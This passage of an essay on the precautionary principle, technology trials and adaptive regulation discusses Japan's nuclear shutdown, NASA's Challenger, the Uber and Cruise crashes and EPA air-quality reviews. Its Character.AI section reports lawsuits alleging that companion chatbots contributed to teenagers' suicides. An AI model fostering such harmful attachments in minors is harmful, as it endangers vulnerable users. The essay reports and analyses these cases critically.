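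Sunstein's asbestos case shows how this could work. Suppose officials forbid any material that could plausibly cause cancer. This rules out asbestos, but also the substitutes that would replace it, so the ban fails the consistency test. Officials could raise the standard of evidence to repeated findings of cancer in exposed workers. Asbestos would still be forbidden, but a substitute with only some worrying animal results would not, so officials could ban asbestos consistently. Or they could keep the original standard and change the precaution, for instance by requiring sealed equipment while chemists look for a safer material.

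Steel's reply is the most useful of the three, because it turns Sunstein's objection into a check officials can run on any proposal. But it doesn't always yield one answer. Officials might consistently favour closing reactors if their standard is based on catastrophic accidents, but keeping them open if it is based on yearly deaths. Officials could also adjust the standard to get the result they already want, so they should publish it before they assess the options.

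### Precaution as a way of appraising options

Stirling thinks the critics mistake precaution for a decision rule. He sees it mainly as a way to investigate when scientists cannot settle the probabilities. Investigators look for gaps in knowledge and for dissenting experts. They examine a product's whole life, including its disposal. PCBs, industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment, escaped when people took old equipment out of service, which a study of normal use would miss. Investigators also ask whether the claimed benefits are real and compare the product with its substitutes.

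Stirling insists on applying the same scrutiny to every option, including doing nothing. He considers it illegitimate to be precautionary about a new technology but not about the one it would replace. This removes the paralysis and provides much of the wide view Sunstein asks for. The two still differ over method, because Stirling denies that analysts can always reduce what they don't know to a single set of probabilities.

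On this view, precaution alone no longer settles a decision. Officials who compare reactors with coal plants in this way must still judge whether a small chance of a meltdown is worse than steady harm from air pollution. Stirling accepts this and wants them to make that judgement openly, through political debate. A broad investigation also takes time, during which the existing arrangement continues, whether or not it is safer.

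He also rejects the charge that precaution blocks innovation. He argues that it steers innovation, because restricting one technology helps its rivals, as when limits on nuclear power favour renewable energy. That may well happen over decades, but in the first years after Japan shut down its reactors, fossil fuels benefited most.

### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's other nuclear stations then stopped operating, power companies burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how the higher prices affected people's health.

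Some regions had depended on nuclear power much more than others, so prices rose by different amounts, by as much as 38 per cent in some places. The three economists used these differences to estimate how prices affected electricity use, and how this affected deaths at different temperatures. They found that people used less energy when prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

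Their 2019 working paper on the same question, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, put the toll at no fewer than 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600. For comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the accident, nearly all connected with the evacuation and not with radiation.

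The study is good evidence for Sunstein's third premise. A restriction can kill people, and here it did so through higher heating bills, which few people would think of when debating reactor safety. The study is much weaker evidence that Japan should have kept its reactors running.

Comparing the shutdown with the accident is a mistake, because the shutdown came afterwards and could not save anyone who died in the evacuation. The relevant comparison is with the deaths it prevented by ruling out another accident, which the economists did not estimate. Their figure also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would make the shutdown look worse.

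The government could have kept the reactors shut and avoided the deaths by helping people pay for winter heating. A shutdown with heating subsidies might have passed Steel's consistency test even if the shutdown alone did not. The government also urged the public to save electricity after the accident, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate.

### How often precaution raises a false alarm

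Critics of precaution often say that it has produced many needless regulations. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature and relevant websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms.

They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they turned first to reviews by international bodies, then to national ones and finally to journal articles.

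Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms on which regulators had acted: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions related to saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms on which no regulator had acted, such as the claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The costs of the four false alarms were mainly economic, although the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

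Their count discredits many of the critics' favourite examples, but it does not show that precaution is mistaken only 5 per cent of the time, because the 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles by people looking for overreactions. Finding an error rate would require a representative sample of precautionary regulations.

The test was also hard to pass, because scientists rarely establish that something is harmless. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A ban can make safety even harder to establish by preventing the use that would have shown a product to be safe. An unsettled case may also later prove to be a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner classed the health risks of mobile phones as unsettled, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably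 do not cause brain cancer.

The more serious problem is that Hansen and Tickner excluded trade-offs between risks, which are the cases Sunstein has in mind. A regulator can be right about a hazard and still leave people less safe by restricting it. A real risk also doesn't justify every measure against it. Hansen and Tickner counted acid rain as a real risk because an official assessment found that it had damaged some highly sensitive American forests, though the same assessment found no known harm to most forest ecosystems. This damage shows that the alarm was not false, but it doesn't show how much governments should have spent in response.

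They also say that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored. This is plausible, and the Environment Agency has documented many ignored warnings, but its case studies are not a representative sample either.

### The innovation principle

The OECD reports that the dispute has grown sharper since supporters of innovation proposed their own principle. From 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, an industry group, urged EU institutions to assess and address the effects on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. The Commission now applies an "innovation principle" when it prepares legislation, although the EU has no agreed definition of it. Some critics see the principle as a lobbyists' device for neutralising precaution. Stirling objects to treating it as equal to the precautionary principle, which negotiators and judges have worked on for decades.

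A modest version of the innovation principle only requires officials to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. Stronger versions create a presumption in favour of the technology. Under what the American writer Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation", people may try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. This gives clear guidance, but it assumes that problems can still be fixed once they appear, which Collingridge doubted.

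In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues that the weak forms of these two principles are compatible. Kaivanto interprets both as requiring regulators to consider the consequences of restricting a harmless technology and of allowing a harmful one. To compare these two errors, Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding how strong a signal must be before acting on it.

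Suppose a test result is *L* times as likely if the technology is harmful as it would be if it were harmless, and let *μ* again be the probability of harm before the test. The regulator should restrict the technology when

*L* > [(1 − *μ*) × cost of wrongly restricting] / [*μ* × cost of wrongly allowing]

In the earlier worked example, the technology brought a benefit of 1 and, if harmful, did damage of 4. For a single period, wrongly restricting it therefore loses 1, and wrongly allowing it causes a net loss of 3. At *μ* = 0.35, the threshold is 0.65/1.05, or about 0.62. An uninformative test has an *L* of 1, which is above the threshold, so the regulator should restrict. A reassuring result with *L* below 0.62 would justify allowing the technology.

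The formula also accounts for the side effects of restriction that Sunstein describes. These harms make a mistaken restriction worse and reduce the benefit of restricting a technology that really is harmful. Both changes raise the threshold, so the regulator needs stronger evidence to restrict but can still use the formula to decide.

If wrongly allowing a technology is expected to do far more harm than wrongly restricting it, or the reverse, hardly any test result could change the decision, so there is no point in waiting for one. In the first case, the regulator restricts the technology at once, which Kaivanto identifies with weak precaution. In the second, the weak innovation principle applies and the regulator allows it at once. When the expected harms are closer, the regulator should wait and monitor.

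The better the tests, the higher the expected cost of wrongly allowing a technology must be, relative to that of wrongly restricting it, before a regulator should restrict it without waiting for results. In Kaivanto's illustration, the decision counts as settled when the chance that a test would reverse it is at most about 0.4 per cent. If test results follow a bell curve, the required cost ratio is about 4 when the average results for harmful and harmless technologies differ by half a standard deviation, about 23 when they differ by one, and about 1,500 when they differ by two.

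People who distrust the tests see no information in the results, so even a slight imbalance in costs determines their choice. Kaivanto suggests that groups with different estimates of those costs could therefore end up at opposite extremes, one wanting no restrictions and the other a complete halt.

Kaivanto's case for compatibility is convincing, but partly because Kaivanto defines the weak forms of both principles as "count both errors". Defined this way, they can hardly conflict, and they add little to a careful cost-benefit analysis. The strong forms remain incompatible because their supporters will not trade health or innovation for anything else. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will fight over every number in the formula.

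Regulators must also be able to name the possible harms before they can estimate how serious an error would be. Kaivanto thinks they can do this for particular applications of AI, but not for general-purpose models, because the possible uses are too open-ended.

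## When experimentation normalises harm and entrenches a technology

Critics of experimentation fear that a trial, once begun, will continue whatever its results. Van de Poel wrote his sixteen conditions partly to prevent this, but a company can call its release an experiment without meeting any of them. Critics argue that using the word "experiment" makes injuries look like data and suggests that people have consented when they have not. They also argue that the people running a trial loosen their standard for acceptable failure after each incident, and that the trial can create so much investment and dependence that nobody can stop it.

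### Injuries that look like data

An engineer who loads a beam until it buckles learns its strength and loses only the beam. *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (2007), a report to the European Commission by the Expert Group on Science and Governance, points out that a wrong prediction in a laboratory does no wider harm. Outside the laboratory, a wrong prediction may injure someone, and the injured person is rarely the one who gains the knowledge.

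Economists who model experimentation weigh the value of what people learn from a trial against the damage it does. Someone who considers only the learning leaves out the damage, and may also overstate the trial's value, since only knowledge that people could not have gained more safely counts in its favour. For example, if a car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian, a crash will reveal the fault, but so would a test with a dummy on a track.

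It is less clear that the word "experiment" itself makes people more tolerant of harm, and one well-known case suggests the opposite. For a week in January 2012, researchers altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds to find out whether emotions spread online. Publishing the test as an experiment in 2014 caused an outcry, although websites test changes on their users every day and few people object. Defenders compared it to ordinary product testing, and critics compared it to research on human subjects. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes both sides as choosing their analogies strategically. The word "experiment" helped the critics, because people expect experimenters to ask permission.

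### The appearance of consent

The Facebook researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes later reported that the policy did not mention research when the experiment took place, and that Facebook added the word four months afterwards.

*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, observes that the notion of an experiment suggests that somebody can cancel or adjust it and that people can withdraw. If neither is true, calling a project an experiment misleads people about their position. Residents of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo tested self-driving cars, could see the trial in their streets but could avoid it only by staying off the roads. One of them, Erik O'Polka, told the New York Times in 2018 that he did not want to be the companies' "real-world mistake". People who know about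 a trial have not necessarily agreed to it, so asking what happens to those who refuse is more revealing than asking whether people knew.

### A moving limit on acceptable failure

The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in 1986, killing seven people, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, and engineers had known for years that gas was eroding them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls what happened in those years the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept results that would once have alarmed them.

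The warnings were hard to interpret. Flights with damaged rings alternated with flights with little or no damage, which persuaded engineers they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Others happened so often that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its own requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

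Reviewers compared the latest damage with damage they had already accepted, and stopped comparing it with the original design. Suppose that each review raises the limit on acceptable damage by 20 per cent. After ten reviews, the limit is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times, its original level, although each increase was small.

Safe returns were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight followed 24 successful shuttle launches. If every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

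NASA's organisation made it harder to stop shuttle flights. The agency had to keep to its launch schedule, partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. Managers did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and it heard about a problem only if engineers already thought it serious.

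The case is awkward evidence against experimentation, though, because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after four flights. Vaughan considers it to have been experimental throughout, because its design kept changing and it met unpredictable conditions on every mission. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to recognise this, and NASA repeatedly promised to do so. But Vaughan reports in *NASA Revisited* that insulating foam was striking the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA went on accepting the risk without a proper analysis. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Although NASA had changed its description of the shuttle, the safety offices at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw, and nobody had been given enough power to stop a launch.

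Limits can also move without a launch schedule. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of the English Lake District. Scientists predicted that lambs there would not stay contaminated for long because the soil would lock the caesium away, as clay does, but the hills are largely peat. When the lambs stayed contaminated, the Expert Group on Science and Governance recounts, the scientists lengthened the forecast and kept the assumption about the soil. A British research council had published a correct account of how caesium behaves in peat in the 1960s, but by 1986 the scientists making the forecast no longer knew of it. The government lifted the last restrictions on Lake District farms in 2012.

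### How a trial becomes hard to stop

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagines an island where drivers may use either side of the road. As more drivers choose the left, it becomes safer for everybody, so a small early lead can determine which side everyone ends up using. Once everyone drives on the left, paying a few drivers a little to change sides would achieve nothing.

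This is a case of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. Suppose somebody gets a value *a* from technology A and *b* from technology B, plus *s* for each person who has already adopted the one they choose. If *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ people have adopted each, they will choose A when

*n*ᴬ − *n*ᴮ > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

Suppose some people value technology B by 10 more than technology A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. The people who prefer B will still choose A once it leads by more than 20 adopters. People who prefer A will choose it too, so from then on everyone picks A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that the economy can settle on a technology that is not the most efficient, and that the usual taxes and subsidies may not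 be enough to change that.

Bergen lists four sources of increasing returns: economies of scale, learning, the expectation that others will adopt, and the benefits of belonging to a large network. Learning is also the purpose of an experiment. Monitored use helps engineers improve the technology on trial but does little for its rivals, so even a well-run trial can hasten lock-in. Many of the resulting commitments are small, but they depend on each other, so undoing one may mean undoing several.

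A hypothetical delivery drone scheme shows how this can defeat a trial. Over the coming years, the drones will do 6 units of damage for each household that uses them, mainly to other people. A household that gives them up loses 2 units, plus 0.05 for every thousand households in the scheme, because local shops close as drones spread. The table gives the totals in thousands of units.

| Households using drones | Damage avoided by withdrawal | Cost of giving drones up | Net gain from withdrawal |
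|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 40,000 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| 80,000 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| 120,000 | 720 | 960 | −240 |

At 120,000 households the drones do more damage than ever, but withdrawing them costs more than it saves. A tax of 3 per household would be enough to make people give up their drones when there are 10,000 users, but at 120,000 it would have to exceed 8.

If the damage becomes visible only at 100,000 households, withdrawal will no longer be worthwhile by the time the trial proves the harm. Before they start, the organisers should therefore estimate how much use it will take to reveal a serious harm and how much use would make withdrawal too expensive. They can raise the second figure by paying some shops to stay open. If giving up a drone always cost 2, withdrawal would be worthwhile at any level of use.

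### Whether the word adds anything

Van de Poel wrote *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* to answer Peterson's complaint that the framework only replaces one moral question with another. A more basic objection is that if every introduction of a technology is an experiment, the word "experiment" doesn't distinguish a careful trial from a reckless launch.

Van de Poel's definition partly answers this objection, since it covers only technologies with which people have little operating experience. But those are the only technologies in dispute, so the word still doesn't distinguish good introductions of them from bad ones.

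The Expert Group on Science and Governance gave a different answer in 2007, six years before Peterson and van de Poel debated in print whether to treat new technologies as experiments. No laboratory can reproduce all the conditions in which people will use even a hammer or a paper clip. Citizens are therefore already taking part in experiments "which are not called by name", and nobody has negotiated the terms with them. Calling these experiments by name raises questions that a product launch does not, such as who helps to design them and interpret the results, and who has a veto. The group admits that there may be no simple solution, but it thinks institutions owe people at least an acknowledgement of their situation.

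It is a good reply to the claim that the word is empty, but a question becomes a duty only when somebody can enforce it, as NASA's promises showed. It is also somewhat unclear who would owe the duty. Kroes notes that a laboratory scientist stands outside the thing under study and intervenes in it. The company, the regulator and the users of an electricity grid or a transport system are all inside it, and any of them may change it for their own reasons.

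The word "experiment" is most useful when people treat it as a factual claim that somebody is learning from the activity and somebody can stop it. Outsiders can check both parts of that claim. The word is meaningless only when an organisation uses it even though nobody is learning from the activity and nobody can stop it.

### Uber and Cruise on public roads

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement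 each time the classification changed. The employee at the wheel, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of staff in each car from two to one.

There had been many warnings. The investigators counted 37 crashes involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, though in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, had emailed colleagues five days before Herzberg's death that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. According to the New York Times, Uber was also struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between driver interventions.

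Uber could stop the trial and did so at once. Arizona was less prepared. It did not review companies' safety plans before they began testing, and Governor Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber to the state, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

California had a stronger system when the General Motors subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

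Cruise needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended them on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had played regulators a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have kept some regulators from seeing it. The department could halt the trial, a power Arizona had not prepared to use, but it depended on Cruise for evidence, much as NASA's safety staff had depended on the agency's engineers.

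Entrenchment is a danger, but heavy investment does not guarantee it. Both companies could still be stopped. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Passengers could go back to ordinary taxis, so the withdrawal caused the public little disruption.

Engineers learned from both crashes. Uber changed its software to expect people away from crossings and put a second employee back in each car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct how they behaved after a collision. An independent body investigated the Uber crash and published its findings, so the public learned more about Uber's failings than it otherwise would have. But these lessons concerned particular faults, and Uber, at least, could have found most of its own on a test track.

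Neither trial could show whether the cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it did no worse. Uber had driven a few million miles. The companies also kept changing their software, so results from the early miles only partly applied to the later cars. Kroes points out that when people redesign a system during an experiment, it is no longer clear what they are learning about.

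### Character.AI

Character.AI, founded by former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, opened its chatbots to the public in 2022. Users could talk to invented characters, including friends and romantic partners, and Americans could sign up from the age of 13. Users saw a notice that everything the characters said was made up. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that a company could launch a digital friend much faster than a digital doctor, because in entertainment making things up is a feature.

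That may be true of false statements, but it leaves out what a child might come to feel about the character making them. The limit on acceptable failure here was generous from the start, so it did not have to be loosened.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had died in 2023. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided in those cases whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

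The company had added safety measures after Garcia sued, and in October 2025, three years after the launch, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It began with a limit of two hours a day and reduced the allowance over about four weeks. People's attachments had entrenched the technology, and the gradual reduction suggests that the company expected some teenagers to find a sudden end difficult.

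No regulator had to approve the launch, so for most of this time only the company could stop it. Lawyers could act only after somebody had been hurt. People also learned little of general use. The lawsuits contained detailed allegations about individual children, and the company could count its users' hours, but neither the allegations nor the usage data could show how similar children fared without the chatbots.

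Nobody had persuaded these families to accept harm by calling the service an experiment. The service was much closer to the unnamed experiments that Felt and Wynne's group described. Calling it an experiment might at least have prompted somebody to ask who was watching for harm to children.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, November 2026). In early December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform. If the court approves the sale, the service will keep running and the buyer will receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

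The trial may thus outlast the company that began it. A buyer may not keep the staff who remember past incidents, and may not feel bound by the old managers' promises. If the company goes bankrupt, people with unpaid claims against it usually have to compete with its other creditors. A regulator who wants monitoring and compensation to continue after a sale should attach those duties to the service and require the money for them in advance.

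### Warning signs

Outsiders can rarely see a company's idea of acceptable harm change, but they can ask for documents. The most important is a written stopping rule dated before the launch, because people who write one after the first serious incident already know which result it has to allow.

People can detect shifting safety limits by comparing the latest incident reports with the original safety plan instead of last month's figures. Relaxing a limit can be reasonable, because organisers who know little at the start may set it too strictly. But it is worrying if they relax a limit just after breaching it, without new tests that explain the breach, or if the person who approves the change would otherwise miss a deadline.

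A missing comparison group is easier to spot. To judge the technology's effects, the organisers need places or people without it, or good figures from before it arrived. Otherwise they can blame any harm on something else and credit the technology with any improvement. A company that releases a product to everyone at once gives up most of its chance to make this comparison.

The last sign is that the operator's revenue depends on the trial continuing. An outsider can ask how much of the operator's income comes from the trial, whether investors or managers get paid when it expands, and who funds the safety staff. Charging users gives the people who would have to stop the trial a reason to doubt bad news, though it does not make the trial improper. The operator can reduce that pressure by setting aside money before the launch to pay for a shutdown, as many governments require mining companies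 to do for mine closures.

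## Writing rules that must be revised

A stopping rule written before a launch commits a trial's organisers to act on bad results. Legislators can commit themselves similarly by stating in a rule when somebody must reconsider it and on what evidence. EU and trade law require authorities to review provisional measures, but set no fixed date for the review. Planned adaptive regulation is stricter because it commits authorities in advance both to reconsider a rule and to gather the evidence for doing so.

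In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) count a rule as planned adaptation only if the authorities promised beforehand to re-evaluate it from scratch and somebody is making an organised effort to produce new facts for that re-evaluation. They then look for American programmes that meet both conditions.

### Five programmes out of 32

American presidents of both parties have told agencies to review their existing rules. Jimmy Carter did so in 1978, Ronald Reagan in 1981, George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Bill Clinton in 1993. Only Bush's order left a public record of what the agencies did, and an economist who had advised on his reforms found it hard to name a specific change that resulted.

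McCray and colleagues collected 32 federal initiatives described as reviews of existing rules. Nineteen belonged to agencies responsible for the environment, health or safety, four belonged to other agencies, and nine covered the whole government. More than half failed an initial check because the researchers could not confirm that the initiative had taken place or that it had changed anything of substance. Six of those that failed were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

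A few of the remaining programmes showed what the researchers call "changing without learning". Officials altered or abolished rules but made no concerted attempt to find out their effects. Others showed "learning without changing". The road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

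Five programmes passed both tests.

| Programme | What prompts a review | Who gathers the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality standards | A five-year deadline | Government scientists, checked by an outside committee |
| Aviation safety | An accident or a near miss | The National Transportation Safety Board |
| Medicines already on sale | Reports of adverse reactions | The Food and Drug Administration |
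| Human nutrition guidelines | A review every five years or so, later only when sponsors paid | Expert panels of the National Academies |
| Animal nutrition guidelines | A new review when sponsors pay | Expert panels of the National Academies |

The researchers found many of their 32 cases by asking around, so five out of 32 should not be read as a success rate. Some of the five also qualify only on a generous reading. The researchers call the medicines programme a weak form of planned adaptation. It relied on busy doctors to suspect a drug they had prescribed and then report it. The nutrition panels lost their regular funding and with it their timetable. Aviation has investigators ready to leave for any crash, but no scheduled review. Only the air-quality programme comfortably meets both criteria.

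The practice is rare for several reasons. Agencies told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. They also worry that people will not obey a rule that may soon change, and that a revision will look like weakness. Established companies have reason to oppose revisions too, even though companies often complain about rules. According to *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of an International Risk Governance Council conference, Kenneth Oye, one of the three researchers, pointed out that these companies have already adapted to the existing rules and expect revisions to make them tougher. In most existing programmes, somebody outside the agency imposed the arrangement.

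The best argument for planned adaptation is that it encourages research. If everyone treats a decision as final, nobody has much reason to pay for studies of whether it was right. A scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a date when new results will matter.

### How the air-quality reviews work

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set health standards with an adequate margin of safety for six common pollutants. In 1977 Congress also required the agency to review each standard every five years. This requirement was a last-minute detail in a compromise between the House and Senate.

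1. The EPA's research staff write an assessment of the scientific evidence on the pollutant's effects.

2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, checks the assessment and recommends any changes to the standard. The law times its advice to arrive about a year before the EPA's deadline.

3. The EPA's policy officials consider whether the science justifies a different standard.

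4. The EPA's administrator proposes a decision, takes public comments and then decides. An administrator who departs from the committee's advice in any important respect must explain why.

5. The EPA identifies the areas that exceed the standard, and the states write plans to clean them up.

The scientists who assess the evidence work somewhat separately from the officials who would have to defend a change. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the administrator may not consider cost when setting a standard. States can consider it later, when they choose how to comply.

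For particulates, the fine solids and droplets that people call soot, Congress also paid for new evidence. It gave the EPA considerably more research money than the agency had requested, and the National Academies guided a ten-year programme on the questions that coming reviews would have to answer. The money was well placed, because controlling particulates appears to produce most of the measured benefits of federal regulation. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the Clean Air Act produced about three-quarters of those benefits and that particulate control produced about 90 per cent of the Act's share, which implies roughly two-thirds of the total.

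The reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. Regulators first limited total suspended particulates, with visible black smoke in mind. Studies then linked ill health more strongly to smaller particles. In 1987 the EPA switched to particles less than 10 micrometres across (PM10), and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres (PM2.5). The duty to start from scratch was important because a review that could only raise or lower the old limit would have left the EPA measuring the wrong particles.

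The timetable has worked less well. The EPA finished its particulate reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, about six to ten years apart. After the agency missed its next deadline following the 1987 review, the American Lung Association sued, and in 1994 a federal court ordered the EPA to finish the review. Several reviews of other pollutants also began only after lawsuits. McCray and colleagues suggest that a cycle longer than five years might be adequate, given the pace of the science. That may be right for particulates, but the longer cycle resulted from the EPA's delays and its opponents' litigation, not from a decision by Congress.

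### The programme in 2026

The EPA's 2020 review, under the first Trump administration, kept the annual limit for PM2.5 at 12 micrograms per cubic metre after the advisory committee split over whether to lower it. In 2024, under President Biden, the EPA cut the limit to 9 after adding newer studies to its scientific assessment. This time all the committee's members agreed that 12 was too high, and a majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10.

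The newer studies explain part of the difference, but the committee had also changed. The Biden administration dismissed its members in 2021 and appointed others. The second Trump administration dismissed the members again in January 2025 (Reilly 2025, *EPA Fires Science Advisers*) and took more than a year to replace them. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) lists a chair and six members, including employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons, and officials from two state agencies. Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, writes that industry representatives have largely replaced the earlier members. This is somewhat overstated, because only two of the seven list an industrial company as their employer. The new committee first met in public on 22 July 2026, according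 to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that is helping some of the dismissed experts continue their work outside government.

Industry groups and a coalition of states had sued to overturn the 2024 limit. In November 2025 the EPA stopped defending its own rule and asked the court to strike it down. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously rejected the request on 26 June in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to cancel policies to avoid the public procedure for repealing them.

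In court, the challengers argued that the EPA may revise a standard early only after the same "thorough review" that the law requires every five years. The judges disagreed, calling the five-year review an "action-forcing device" meant to stop standards from falling behind the science. They reasoned that requiring a full review before every early revision would prevent the EPA from responding promptly. An early revision must still protect health and have adequate reasons, and it does not excuse the agency from the next full review.

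This makes standards easier to loosen as well as to tighten. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted that the current EPA, which wanted to reconsider the limit, now knows it can do so without a thorough review.

The limit of 9 is in force but has led to little cleanup so far, because the EPA missed its deadline for naming the areas that exceed it. In July a federal court in California ordered the agency to name them by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). In August industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the June judgment (Chemnick, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, 2026). The states' own petition, from the Kentucky Attorney General, also challenges the ban on considering cost when the EPA revises a standard early.

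For the other five pollutants the cycle has largely stopped. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), an April post by the law firm, reports that the reviews of ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide were all overdue. The last review of carbon monoxide ended in 2011. The five-year duty works only when someone with the right to sue expects to like the result. In earlier years environmental groups would have sued, but nobody had, because those groups feared that a review by this EPA would weaken the standards.

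### Rules that lapse unless somebody renews them

If the EPA misses a review, the old standard stays in force, whereas a rule with a sunset clause would expire. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás compared American, German and Dutch practice in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) and recommends wider use of sunset clauses, particularly where technology changes quickly.

The engineer Granger Morgan gave the IRGC conference an example of a problem that mandatory revision might prevent. When metal casting was less reliable, regulators required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan feared that regulators would write a similar rule for 3D-printed metal parts and never revisit it.

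Neither experimentation nor precaution is a neutral default, because people who prefer what happens when nobody acts only have to block a decision, which is usually easier than winning one.

| | Lapses unless renewed | Continues unless repealed |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction | Favours producers of the restricted product | Favours people at risk, and companies that have already paid to comply |
| A permission | Favours people at risk, because the company must make its case again | Favours the company and its customers |

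Congress passed the American ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause. The ban expired in September 2004 because Congress did not vote to renew it, so gun makers did not have to win a repeal.

The EU approves pesticides for a limited time, normally up to ten years for a first approval. Producers of the three restricted neonicotinoids withdrew their applications for renewal, and all three approvals expired between January 2019 and December 2020.

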